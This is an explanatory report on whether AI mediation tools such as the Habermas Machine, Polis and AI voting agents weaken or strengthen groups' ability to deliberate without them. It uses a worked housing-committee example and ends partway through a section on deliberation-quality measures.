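# How AI mediation of group discussion affects people's ability to deliberate without it

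## What deliberation asks of a group, and why help can strengthen or weaken it

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, listen to others' reasons and work towards a shared judgement. Juries deliberate, and so do school boards, residents' committees and citizens' assemblies, which bring randomly selected members of the public together to advise on a policy. Developers now build AI tools that collect people's opinions and write a statement meant to express common ground, or that post summaries and questions while a group talks. Such a tool may make a discussion quicker or fairer while it is in use, but its effect on the group's ability to deliberate unaided shows only when the group next meets without it. The group may then deliberate better than it otherwise would have, about as well, or worse.

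Scholars define deliberation in different ways. In *Defending Democracy Through Deliberative Capacity Building* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the political theorist John Dryzek defines it minimally as communication in which people weigh and reflect on preferences, values and interests that bear on a common concern. This definition doesn't require a decision, but according to Tufts University's *Deliberative democracy*, many practitioners do, and use that requirement to distinguish deliberation from dialogue. *A conceptual definition and theoretical model of public deliberation*, by Burkhalter, Gastil and Kelshaw, deals with small face-to-face groups. It requires careful analysis of the problem and adds a condition of equality, that everyone has an adequate chance to speak. In *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* ("DelibTech" is short for deliberative technology),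 DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, requires people to justify their claims, listen attentively and respectfully, and reach a shared decision. This last definition best fits a committee with business to settle, provided that "shared" does not mean unanimous, since someone who loses a vote can still have helped to form the judgement.

In an invented example, a twelve-member committee runs a housing cooperative and meets once a month. In March it has money for one large repair and must choose between the lift and the roof. Amina wants to fix the lift first because two tenants on the fourth floor cannot manage the stairs when it breaks down. Tom prefers the roof, but he repeats her point to check that he has understood it, then asks how often the lift has failed. The answer is nine times since autumn. Joan objects that a leak has already damaged two flats and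 that another winter could double the bill. The members then start discussing who hired the last roofer, until Luis returns them to the decision with a summary. Everybody accepts that the building needs both repairs, he says, but they disagree about which delay would do more harm. His summary helps them find some common ground, since nobody wants a tenant stranded or another flat flooded, and a temporary patch on the roof costs little. They vote nine to three to fix the lift, patch the roof and save for the rest.

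Luis did some of a facilitator's work there, though nobody had given him the job. A facilitator is a person or program that guides how a group talks, through turns, summaries and questions, without deciding the matter. According to DemocracyNext, a competent human facilitator has to keep time, draw out quieter people, notice who has power over whom, leave room for silence and keep track of the discussion, all at once.

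An AI mediator is any AI system that stands between members of a group or guides their discussion. A live AI facilitator posts summaries, questions or prompts during the conversation, and could have supplied Luis's summary several minutes before he did. A statement-drafting tool, such as the Habermas Machine, collects individual views and writes a text from them. It could have collected all twelve members' opinions before the meeting and written a paragraph about lifts and roofs that most of them would sign. The decision might have been just as good, but Tom would not have had to restate a view he disagreed with, and Luis would not have had to work out what the quarrel was about. Substitution occurs when a tool does work that participants would otherwise have practised.

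### Whose capacity?

Deliberative capacity is how well a group, or a person in it, can deliberate without the help being studied. For example, if a committee always has a human chair and is trying out an AI summariser, its capacity is how well it can deliberate with the chair but without the summariser.

People take their own skills with them when they leave a group, but the group's shared habits stay behind. If Luis moves away and joins a school board, he can still summarise well. But suppose the committee he left always asks, before a vote, whether anyone has an objection that nobody has answered. New members pick this up within a meeting or two, and the habit survives Luis's departure, but he cannot keep it up alone on a school board whose members rush to vote. A group of skilled people can still have terrible shared habits. DemocracyNext likewise treats deliberation as a group activity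 that draws on individual and collective skills, which affect each other.

The distinction matters for reading evidence, because it is much easier to study people one at a time. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that people learn civic competence through practice. They observe that existing AI systems mostly support a process or produce a collective output, and do not let individuals practise the skill. They tried their own practice platform on 44 students, who each worked with an interface. Such a study can measure gains in individuals, but whether a committee of those people would run better meetings remains an inference.

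Political theorists also apply the phrase to whole political systems. On the Blog of the APA, Dryzek defines deliberative capacity as the degree to which a system has structures to host deliberation that is "authentic, inclusive, and consequential". *Democratization as Deliberative Capacity Building*, an earlier article by Dryzek, offers a framework for identifying what each part of such a system contributes. A country could raise its capacity by setting up new citizens' assemblies, or by making its parliament more deliberative, without any existing committee getting better at deliberating. The housing cooperative can therefore learn very little about its summariser from findings about political systems.

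### Performance with help and ability without it

Assisted performance is how well a group deliberates with the tool, and unassisted performance is how well it does so without it. The educational psychologists Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) made a similar distinction in *Partners in Cognition*. They separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person is using it, from effects *of* it, which show up later when the person works alone. They called what remains a "cognitive residue" and argued that both kinds of effect depend on how mindfully the person engages with the technology.

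Research on training gives reason to doubt that better meetings now will lead to better meetings later. *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992) describes an experiment in which people learned an arm movement that had to reverse direction twice and take a set time. Some learners saw their timing error after every attempt, while others saw a graph of their errors after every five or every fifteen attempts. During practice, the people who got feedback on every attempt were the most accurate. Two days later, when everyone performed the movement without feedback, the order reversed, and the learners who had seen a graph after every fifteen attempts did best.

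A memory experiment in the same article shows how badly practice scores can mislead people about which method works better. People learned invented names and took three practice tests on each. When the three tests on a name followed one another directly, they answered about 95% correctly in practice but recalled 33% half an hour later. When four or five other items separated the tests, they answered about 43% correctly in practice and recalled 41% after the same delay.

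Schmidt and Bjork are tentative about the causes. Frequent feedback guides the learner towards the right movement, but it may also become part of the task, so that performance suffers when the feedback is removed. It may also keep learners from attending to their own sense of the movement, which they need to detect errors by themselves. More generally, Schmidt and Bjork propose that practice prepares people for a later test to the extent that it exercises the mental processes the test will demand. Difficulty is not useful in itself, and in one experiment they cite, extra tasks inserted into the practice made people perform worse both during practice and afterwards.

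Suppose a live AI facilitator summarises the committee's discussion every ten minutes. Meetings may well improve while it runs, but members no longer have to notice when the discussion drifts, which they will need to do when the summaries stop. This account is plausible, but it extrapolates a long way, from arm movements and lists of names to arguments among twelve people. The closest evidence in the article is a study of people learning the programming language LISP, in which less feedback also led to poorer performance during practice but better retention. For AI help specifically, DemocracyNext cites Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that people did worse in mathematics and reading comprehension once the AI was taken away. All of these studies measured individuals, so they justify suspicion about the committee's summariser but do not predict how large any effect on the committee would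 be.

Learning can also occur without improving performance. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Nicholas Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) describe a classic experiment with rats in a maze. One group got no food at the goal for ten days and made about as many errors as rats that never got any. On the eleventh day the experimenters introduced food, and the group's errors dropped to about the level of rats that had received it from the start. The rats had been learning the maze even though their performance hadn't shown it. Similarly, people whose performance doesn't improve while they use a tool may still have learned something.

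Schmidt and Bjork report that when researchers compared practice schedules for keyboard skills, people learned least from the schedules they liked most. A committee's enthusiasm for its AI summariser is therefore poor evidence of its members' skill at deliberating, though it is worth knowing about for other reasons.

### Tools that leave an ability behind

In the Nautilus essay *Will A.I. Harm Us?*, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, divides cognitive artifacts, meaning aids to memory, search or calculation, into complementary and competitive ones. His clearest example of a complementary artifact is the abacus. With enough practice, expert users can calculate on a mental model of the frame, so they keep the ability when the abacus is gone. Competitive artifacts, such as mechanical calculators and satellite navigation, also amplify what a person can do, but people deprived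 of them are, in his words, "no better than when we started".

John Danaher, writing for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, explains the difference between an abacus and a calculator by what the user can see. The calculator's interface hides the steps, so the user has nothing to rebuild in the mind. Danaher also complains that Krakauer is not very precise about his two terms, and this matters because "competitive" has come to cover two different outcomes. Krakauer's phrase describes somebody who ends up where they began. DemocracyNext, which applies the distinction to deliberation, calls a tool complementary if the underlying capacity persists without it and competitive if the capacity degrades, which would leave the person less capable than when they began.

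For the housing committee, the equivalent of the abacus might be a card with four questions: who has not spoken, which objection has no answer yet, what do we agree on, and what are we deciding? Members can see how the card works, and after a year they may ask the questions without it. A finished consensus statement is closer to the calculator, but the effect of either kind of tool could depend on how people use it. Members who argue with an AI summary and correct it aloud get some practice at summarising, which they would miss if they approved it without discussion.

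DemocracyNext treats the distinction as an empirical question but concedes that many technologies have not been tested this way, so it reasons from a tool's design to its likely effect. This is a sensible way to choose what to test, but it can't establish the effect of any particular tool. The paper also points out that a calculator may weaken mental arithmetic while opening the way to more advanced mathematics, so anyone judging "capacity" has to specify which ability they mean. It raises the same doubt about human facilitators, since one who does all the work can leave a group no more able to guide itself than when it arrived.

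### Losing a skill and never gaining one

A withdrawal test directly measures whether a tool has changed groups' ability to deliberate without it. The test takes the tool away and compares the unassisted performance of groups that had it with that of groups that never did. If the groups that had the tool do better, it improved their ability. If there is no difference, the tool's benefits ended when it was removed, but it did not reduce the groups' skill. If they do worse, the tool left them less able than they would have been had they never used it.

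In such a test, "unchanged" means unchanged relative to the other groups. Both sets of groups may have improved over the months simply because they kept meeting. "Worse" is even harder to interpret, because quite different histories can produce the same gap. The invented scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, all represent meetings without the tool.

| What happened | Groups that had the tool, before and after | Groups that never had it, before and after | Gap at the end |
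|---|---|---|---|
| They lost a skill | 50, then 40 | 50, then 50 | 10 points worse |
| They failed to gain one | 50, then 50 | 50, then 60 | 10 points worse |
| They gained less | 50, then 55 | 50, then 65 | 10 points worse |

A group can fail to gain a skill without losing one it had, and detecting each requires a different comparison. Researchers can detect a loss by measuring the group's unassisted performance before the tool is introduced and again after it is removed. That comparison can't detect a missing gain, because a group that scores 50 both times might have improved without the tool. Detecting a missing gain requires similar groups that spent the same months practising without the tool. If the first group's score falls and the scores of these comparison groups fall just as far, the tool was probably not the cause.

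Medical educators have names for these outcomes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) distinguishes deskilling, in which clinicians lose a capability they already have, from never-skilling, in which they do not develop it. A third term, mis-skilling, describes people absorbing a system's errors into their own later reasoning. A committee could do something similar if it learned from its AI summariser to treat lone objections as noise. The paper proposes a framework and largely leaves out team reasoning, so its terms apply to groups more readily than any findings do.

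The medical evidence is thin and often seems contradictory, according to a news article in the journal JMIR. Its main example is a study in which endoscopists found slightly fewer adenomas (growths that can turn cancerous) after a period of AI-assisted procedures than before it. This is the right kind of comparison for detecting a loss of skill, but on its own it cannot rule out the effect of other changes over the same period. It also does not apply to trainees who never learned to find adenomas unaided.

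Both things can happen in one committee. Luis was good at summarising before the tool came and may get rusty. Three members who joined in the same month as the tool don't have that skill and may go years without learning it.

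## Finding out which work a tool takes from the participants

A withdrawal test takes months, but a group can find out in an evening which parts of its work a tool would take over. It needs only a simple audit:

1. List the steps of a deliberation as the group carries them out, from forming a first opinion to taking a vote.
2. Beside each step, write who does it without the tool and who does it with the tool. The answer may be all the members, one member, the tool or nobody.
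3. For each step, note what the participants still practise when they use the tool.

The "without" entries should describe a real meeting, because every tool looks harmful when compared with an ideal one. In March, for example, only Luis summarised the argument about the lift and the roof. A tool that writes summaries would take that practice away from Luis, while the other eleven members would lose only the chance to try summarising at a later meeting. The possible answers should include "nobody", because a tool can remove a step without performing it. If members send in their opinions from home, they don't interrupt each other, so they don't learn to handle interruptions.

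The notes on practice should distinguish making something from judging it. A member who approves a tool's summary of a quarrel between neighbours has practised reading critically, but not putting the quarrel into words. If Schmidt and Bjork are right that practice helps most when it exercises the processes a later test demands, she will be less ready to summarise unaided than someone who has written summaries all year.

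Like any judgement from a tool's design, an audit only identifies the skills most at risk, which are the ones worth measuring.

### Seven capacities to check

People who list the steps of a meeting tend to follow the agenda, so they miss work that agendas don't list, such as putting up with conflict. A list of capacities helps to catch such omissions. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (July 2026) proposed seven capacities in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, the executive summary of DemocracyNext's paper. They call these capacities "muscles" because they expect practice to strengthen them and disuse to weaken them. The table adapts their examples of how AI could take over each kind of work or leave it with people.

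| Capacity | What people do | The tool takes over if it… | People keep the work if the tool… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Examine their own values and beliefs | infers a person's position from demographic data | asks the person to put their values into words |
| Reasoning | Weigh evidence and competing claims | supplies ready-made conclusions | turns a dense briefing into a podcast or video |
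| Dialogue | Listen, respond, take turns and give reasons | writes a person's contribution | translates what other people say |
| Vulnerability | Share feelings, tolerate conflict and take in others' experiences | softens harsh language before anyone hears it | flags a strong objection that the group has passed over |
| Collaboration | Move from individual views to a shared judgement | presents its own summary as the group's view | offers a rough summary for the group to revise |
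| Imagination | Picture alternatives in enough detail to discuss them | supplies the alternatives | finds precedents from elsewhere |
| Facilitation | Guide a discussion and help others learn to | decides who speaks and when | privately tells a novice facilitator who hasn't spoken |

The seven capacities are a proposal, and nobody has validated them as a scale. DemocracyNext drew them from its experience of running deliberative processes and from comments by practitioners and academics. It says the list isn't exhaustive, the capacities overlap, and researchers still have to develop ways to measure them. A committee can therefore use them as a checklist, but a total such as "five of seven capacities preserved" would be meaningless.

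Some losses also matter more than others. DemocracyNext thinks participants lose almost nothing when AI handles transcription, translation and scheduling, since they would have learned little about deliberating from doing these tasks. It thinks handing over a first-pass summary is a real loss, but one that may be worth accepting. In Esch-sur-Alzette, for instance, a 40-person citizens' assembly worked in seven languages. At the end of the day, an AI tool gave each member a summary in their own language, after a facilitator had reviewed it, and the members then had a common text to discuss and revise. DemocracyNext objects most strongly to handing over facilitation, contact with other people, or the work of sorting out what a discussion amounts to. Facilitators have given it anecdotal, firsthand reports that energy leaves the room when AI does the sorting.

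### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to act as a "caucus mediator", one who meets each party privately before proposing something that all of them might accept. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), describe a procedure that takes a group of about five people roughly fifteen minutes per question:

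1. **Private opinions.** Each person has five minutes to write a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average length was 65 words, and people usually gave reasons as well as a position.
2. **Candidate statements.** A language model reads all the opinions and writes sixteen possible group statements.
3. **Predicted rankings.** Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the sixteen.
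4. **Simulated election.** The program combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements for the group to see.
5. **Real ranking.** The participants rate and rank those statements, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. **Critiques.** Each person privately writes what they think of the winning statement.
7. **Revision.** The program drafts and selects again, now using the critiques too. The participants rank the new statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

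The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. Suppose five members of the housing committee rank three statements: "lift only", "roof first", and "lift now with a roof patch". Two members prefer "lift only", two prefer "roof first", and all four put the patch second. Only the fifth member prefers the patch, but it beats each of the other statements by three to two, so it wins. When no statement beats all the others, the method compares chains of pairwise victories and judges each chain by its narrowest win. It also prevents nearly identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all sixteen statements.

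In a follow-up paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. This is also the part of the procedure closest to what Luis did in March, when he worked out a description of the quarrel that both sides could accept. The participants' share of the work is smaller. The political theorist Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), counts four occasions on which they step in, two to write and two to evaluate, always alone. (His count leaves out the final choice between the two winners.)

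### What the 2024 experiments measured

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 with a total of 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The system used versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model could draft statements. A better model would write better ones, but the participants would still have the same tasks.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. These mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.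 Neither the machine nor the human mediators could revise their statements in response to critiques. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

Other groups did go through the critique stage, and preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had worked for it. The researchers therefore asked 245 more participants to write critiques, then compare statements from a version of the machine that had read the critiques with statements from one that hadn't. These participants ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher. Critiquing therefore affects the text, and an audit should record it as work that participants still do.

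The machine also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. However, participants said their view had not changed in 60.3% of rounds and had come closer to the group's in 30.1%.

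A comparison set of 372 participants read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their agreement didn't change. Tessler and colleagues call this unmediated exchange, but the participants didn't talk to each other, so the experiment compares the machine with silent reading, not with conversation. Groups also seemed to converge in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that private mediation may have this effect whether a person or a machine does it.

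The results for minorities are mixed, because a text can give dissenters more than their share of space while the group moves away from them. Where groups disagreed at the start, the smaller side made up 29% of the members on average. The researchers estimated from a numerical analysis of the texts that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share of the members, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants still tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

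The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks, and found a similar rise in agreement. All the results measure how people did with the machine's help, and nobody tested whether these participants, or any of the others, were better or worse at finding common ground without it afterwards.

### What later work has added

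Later publications have mostly questioned how to interpret these findings. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suggest that participants may have rated the process highly because they thought it was objective, perhaps after misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method. Participants did know that an algorithm had written the group statements. If Cohen and Kugelberg are right, their point matters for the audit as well as the ratings, because people who assume a draft is neutral have less reason to criticise it, and criticism is one of the few tasks they still have.

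The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues proposes ways to let people see more of the process. The program could show people its predictions of their preferences and let them correct mistakes. Making these corrections might also give people some extra practice in self-reflection. A thousand residents could form a hundred groups of ten, each with its own statement. The program could then look for agreement among clusters of groups, and people could inspect the text at every level. These are designs for future tools and have no results yet.

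### Voting on statements with Polis

Polis is an open-source platform that maps the opinions in a large group. The organiser posts short statements, and participants respond to them one at a time with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can add their own statements but can't write replies to anyone else's.

The software stores the votes in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the votes vary most, to reduce the grid to a flat map where people who vote alike sit close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups by assigning each person to the nearest of several centres and moving the centres until they settle.

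To find statements with support across groups, Polis estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula: divide the number of agreeing votes by all the group's votes on the statement, after adding 1 to the first number and 2 to the second, so that a statement without votes starts at one half. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together. Suppose the twelve committee members fall into a group of eight and a group of four, and that two statements each win nine votes:

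| Statement | Group of eight | Group of four | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix the lift first" | 8 agree: 9/10 = 0.90 | 1 agrees: 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.30 |
| "Patch the roof this month" | 6 agree: 7/10 = 0.70 | 3 agree: 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.47 |

An ordinary count would put the two level, but Polis ranks the patch higher because both groups support it.

According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, the map lets people see where they stand and what those who think differently believe. This could support self-reflection, and participants also practise judging claims and writing short ones. But much of what they see depends on other people's choices. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Conveners wrote a median of 23 statements before voting opened, and about half of the conveners let others see new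 statements only after approving them. Participants had access to less than half of the statements that people generated.

The software also favours popular statements when it chooses what to show next. Gelauff calculates that, after ten votes, a statement everyone supports has 121 times the priority of an otherwise equal one that everyone rejects. (A bug disabled this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026.) Participants may therefore see fewer unpopular statements, which are often the ones that would test their tolerance for disagreement.

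The groups are less certain than they look. Polis always reports between two and five, even if people hardly differ. It also starts each calculation from the previous one, so the order of events affects the result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched the one Polis had reported in only 70 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right. People may discuss "the three camps" in their organisation even though a slightly different calculation might have found two.

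### Sending an AI representative

Polis still needs people to vote. Low, Duys and colleagues built and studied Habermolt, a public platform where an AI agent can vote for its user (*HABERMOLT*, 2026). The agent interviews the user and keeps a written record of their views. It then joins discussions on its own schedule, writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate group statements and sometimes drafts one. The platform combines the agents' rankings using the Schulze method. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email asks them to review one of its actions.

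The agents seem to represent people rather loosely. Low and colleagues scored the textual similarity of opinions within each discussion, with higher scores meaning more alike. Opinions that agents wrote from stored records scored 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the specific topic scored 0.649. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agent-written opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer records of a user's views didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

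Users rarely correct this. Of the 91 people whose agents on the platform had submitted an opinion, 8 had ever revised one, though some of the others may have been satisfied with what was submitted. A tool may allow people to check and correct its work, but they practise those skills only if they use the option. The audit's "with the tool" entries should therefore record what people actually do, which can't be learned from the manual.

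DemocracyNext argues that AI representatives leave people no chance to exercise any of the seven capacities. This holds for the agents that join discussions unprompted, but is too strong for the topic interviews, in which users still have to say what they think. Low and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation is supposed to change people's views through reasoned exchange, and that Habermolt hands most of this exchange to agents. They leave open whether the humans' views change at all.

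### Tools that leave people talking

Other tools, including live AI facilitators, add something to a conversation but leave people to conduct it. One such tool, described in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), introduces an argument that a small group hasn't mentioned, which the members can take up or ignore. It does some of the imagining and reasoning for them, but they still have to answer each other.

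How a group uses a tool can matter as much as its design. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a process in Taiwan that begins with Polis. Moderators take the statements that divided people, invite members of different opinion groups to explain their reasoning, and then ask everyone to vote again. Polis alone involves no listening or replying, but in this process it selects the subjects on which people most need to do both. An audit should therefore cover the whole meeting, including what happens after the software has finished.

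### Is it deliberation if nobody meets?

Some critics don't consider the Habermas Machine a tool for deliberation. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that automated consensus-finding without human interaction cannot reasonably count as deliberation. On this view, trust, empathy and respect develop through the friction of dealing with other people, and the 2024 experiments didn't measure whether participants came to respect those they disagreed with. Palomo Hernández adds that the machine removes the need for people to be skilled at giving one another reasons.

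*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related complaint about the machine's goal. Volpe argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who treated openness to agreement as a precondition of deliberation but didn't make consensus its purpose. This criticism is weaker against the machine's procedure than against its name. As the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues points out, a group statement can record where members agree and where they disagree, and so provide the agenda for their next discussion.

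Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation gives people little opportunity to build trust or empathy, but they reply that people who write privately may be franker and needn't worry about how others will judge them. They also cite surveys from the 2024 experiments. In most cases participants felt that they had influenced the outcome, and they almost never felt unwelcome pressure to adopt a view. They often reported learning about the issue and about other people's opinions. Tessler and colleagues leave it to research to determine whether personal contact is necessary for a good proposal, or for people to stand by it later.

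Participants' reports that they influenced the statement are credible, because the experiment with and without critiques showed that what people wrote improved the statement in the group's eyes. But they were influencing a text, and did not practise the different skill of persuading a neighbour who can answer back. Their reports of learning are weaker evidence, since people gave them straight after taking part and may have overestimated what they learned. Even if these reports are accurate, they concern knowledge of other people's views, and someone can know exactly why a neighbour is worried and still handle the disagreement badly in a meeting.

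Users of the Habermas Machine do part of what this report defines as deliberation. They give reasons, and their critiques and rankings help form a shared judgement. But they see other people's reasons only after the program has blended them, and they don't discuss the issue with each other. The critics are therefore right that an important part of deliberation is missing, though that doesn't make the resulting statement bad.

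How much it matters that a tool takes over part of the work depends on what people would otherwise have done. Twelve neighbours who meet every month would lose some of the practice they already get in talking to each other. A thousand strangers who would never have met lose no such practice, and they gain a say. This is why the trade-off between scale and practice looks different for a city than for a committee.

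### The committee's audit

Suppose the housing committee had used a tool like the Habermas Machine to settle the question of the lift and the roof. Members would have written their opinions at home, ranked the drafts, criticised the winning draft and ranked the revisions. In March they would have met only to vote on the final statement. The table compares this process with the meeting they actually held.

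The tool would have given members more practice at explaining their views, because it requires everyone to write down their reasons, whereas at the real meeting a quiet member could vote without giving any. Members would lose the most practice in answering other people and guiding the discussion. The committee could recover much of the practice in answering others by bringing the winning draft to the meeting and criticising it aloud. This would change the entries for reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability and collaboration without changing the software, but members would still get no practice at writing the first draft.

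| Step | Capacity | Who did it in March, without the tool | Who would do it with the tool | What members would still practise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form a view | Self-reflection | Each member, some of them while listening | Each member, in writing and alone | Stating a view and the reasons for it, probably more than before |
| Check the facts | Reasoning | Tom, by asking how often the lift had failed | Nobody, unless a member thinks to include the facts | Assessing claims in a draft, without being able to question whoever made them |
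| Answer other people's reasons | Dialogue | Amina, Tom and Joan, face to face | Nobody directly; members comment on a draft | Criticising a text; no listening or replying |
| Face the people a decision may hurt | Vulnerability | Everyone in the room | Nobody, until the vote | Very little |
| Think of further options | Imagination | The members, who came up with the roof patch | Any member who writes one in; the tool may combine them | Suggesting options alone, without building on someone else's |
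| Say what the group agrees and disagrees about | Collaboration | Luis, with the others listening | The tool | Choosing between drafts and correcting them |
| Keep the discussion on track and fair | Facilitation | Luis, when it drifted | The tool's fixed sequence of tasks | Nothing |
| Decide | Collaboration | All twelve, by vote | All twelve, by vote | Voting, but on wording that the tool supplied |

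## Choosing measures of a group's ability to deliberate

The committee's audit suggests that with a tool like the Habermas Machine, members would mainly lose practice in answering other people and guiding a discussion. To find out whether those skills had weakened, researchers would have to score the committee's unassisted meetings. They can do this in several ways, but each measures only part of deliberation. An AI mediator can raise any of these scores while it is running, so researchers have to score the group after the tool has been removed. Even then, if they choose the topic carelessly, the scores can reflect work the tool did earlier.

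### Scoring what people say

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) is a coding scheme that scores contributions for justification, respect and constructiveness. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, designed it for parliamentary debates and based it on Habermas's account of how people ought to argue. Coders use seven categories to score each speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or shouldn't happen. One category records whether anyone stopped the speaker from taking part normally. That makes little sense in a group chat, so Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, replaced it with engagement, which records whether a message responds to what others have said.

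Suppose two members of the housing committee post in its group chat before the March vote. Joan writes, "We should do the roof first." Amina writes, "Joan's right about the leak. Another winter could double the bill, and we'd all pay for that. But two tenants on the fourth floor can't manage the stairs, so every breakdown traps them at home. Let's fix the lift now and patch the roof until we can afford the rest."

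| Category | Possible scores | Joan | Amina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 = monologue; 1 = responds to others | 0 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 = no reason; 1 = a reason with no clear link to the demand; 2 = one complete justification; 3 = two or more | 0 | 3 |
| Content of justification | 0 = no appeal to the common good; 1 = an appeal to it | 0 | 1 |
| Respect for the groups affected | 0 = only negative remarks; 1 = neither negative nor positive; 2 = at least one positive remark | 1 | 1 |
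| Respect for others' demands | Same as above | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 = ignores them; 1 = disparages them; 2 = acknowledges them neutrally; 3 = values them | 0 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 = holds a position; 1 = offers a compromise that belongs to another debate; 2 = offers a compromise on the matter at hand | 0 | 2 |
| Total (out of 14) | | 2 | 12 |

The content row is simplified. The full scheme has separate codes for appeals to a group's interests, to the greatest good of the greatest number and to the needs of the worst off, and one speech can receive several of them. Steenbergen and colleagues reduced these to a yes or no on the common good when they added up their index, and the table does the same. Amina scores only 1 for respect for demands because she praises Joan's argument about the leak but not Joan's proposal. Another coder might give her a higher score.

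Li and colleagues scored each group by averaging the totals of all its relevant messages, which gives 7 here. This average gives the most weight to whoever posts most. As a check, they also averaged each person's messages before averaging across the group, which removes that problem. However, Amina would still have scored lower if she had split her argument across three messages, so groups with different typing habits are hard to compare.

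Coders can apply the scheme fairly consistently. Two of its designers independently coded 56 speeches from a 1998 debate in the House of Commons and agreed on 91.5% of their judgements, but on only 73% of those about level of justification. Coders who didn't design the scheme might well agree less. Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009), in *Conclusion and research outlook*, point out that consistent coding doesn't prove that the index measures deliberation. According to Bächtiger and Lindell, research has also produced no threshold for high or low quality. A committee that averages 7 has therefore learned very little until it knows how similar groups score, which it could learn from a withdrawal test.

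The more serious gap for anyone studying AI mediators is that the DQI mostly leaves out facilitation, so a committee could lose its ability to run a meeting and keep the same score. Under the original rules, coders would skip Luis's summary and Tom's clarifying question about how often the lift had failed, because neither makes a demand. Li and colleagues score any message that engages with the policy, which would probably include both, but they still exclude procedural remarks such as "we haven't heard from everyone yet".

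Coding chat messages by their purpose also helps. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, with categories that included asking others for information and coordinating how the group would decide. Their two human coders reached a kappa of 0.78 for the first and 0.71 for the second, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Counting such messages takes little extra work once someone has a transcript.

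An AI mediator could raise a group's Discourse Quality Index (DQI) score by asking "Can you say why?" whenever somebody posts an opinion without a reason. People would then give more reasons, but they might no longer do so once the mediator stopped asking.

### Checking whether reasons and choices match

People can speak politely and give good reasons without affecting how anyone else thinks. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) therefore measures the result of a discussion, namely whether people who agree on the considerations also agree on the options, and vice versa. Each person privately rates 20 to 40 statements about an issue (the considerations) and ranks a small number of options (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, *How Deliberation Happens*, 2023). Researchers then calculate two correlations for every pair of people, one between their ratings and one between their rankings. A correlation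 of 1 means two people's answers follow the same pattern, and −1 means they follow opposite patterns.

Niemeyer and Veri introduced the index in a 2022 chapter, *Deliberative reason index*, and Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, restates its formula. If a pair's correlation is *r* on considerations and *q* on options, their distance from perfect consistency is

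*d* = |*r* − *q*| / √2

and the group's score is

DRI = (λ − 2*d̄*) / λ

where *d̄* is the average distance and λ is a scaling constant. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a simpler version, which is identical if λ is √2/2:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average of |*r* − *q*| over all pairs)

Here are invented figures for three members of the committee:

| Pair | Considerations (*r*) | Options (*q*) | Gap |
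|---|---|---|---|
| Amina and Tom | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
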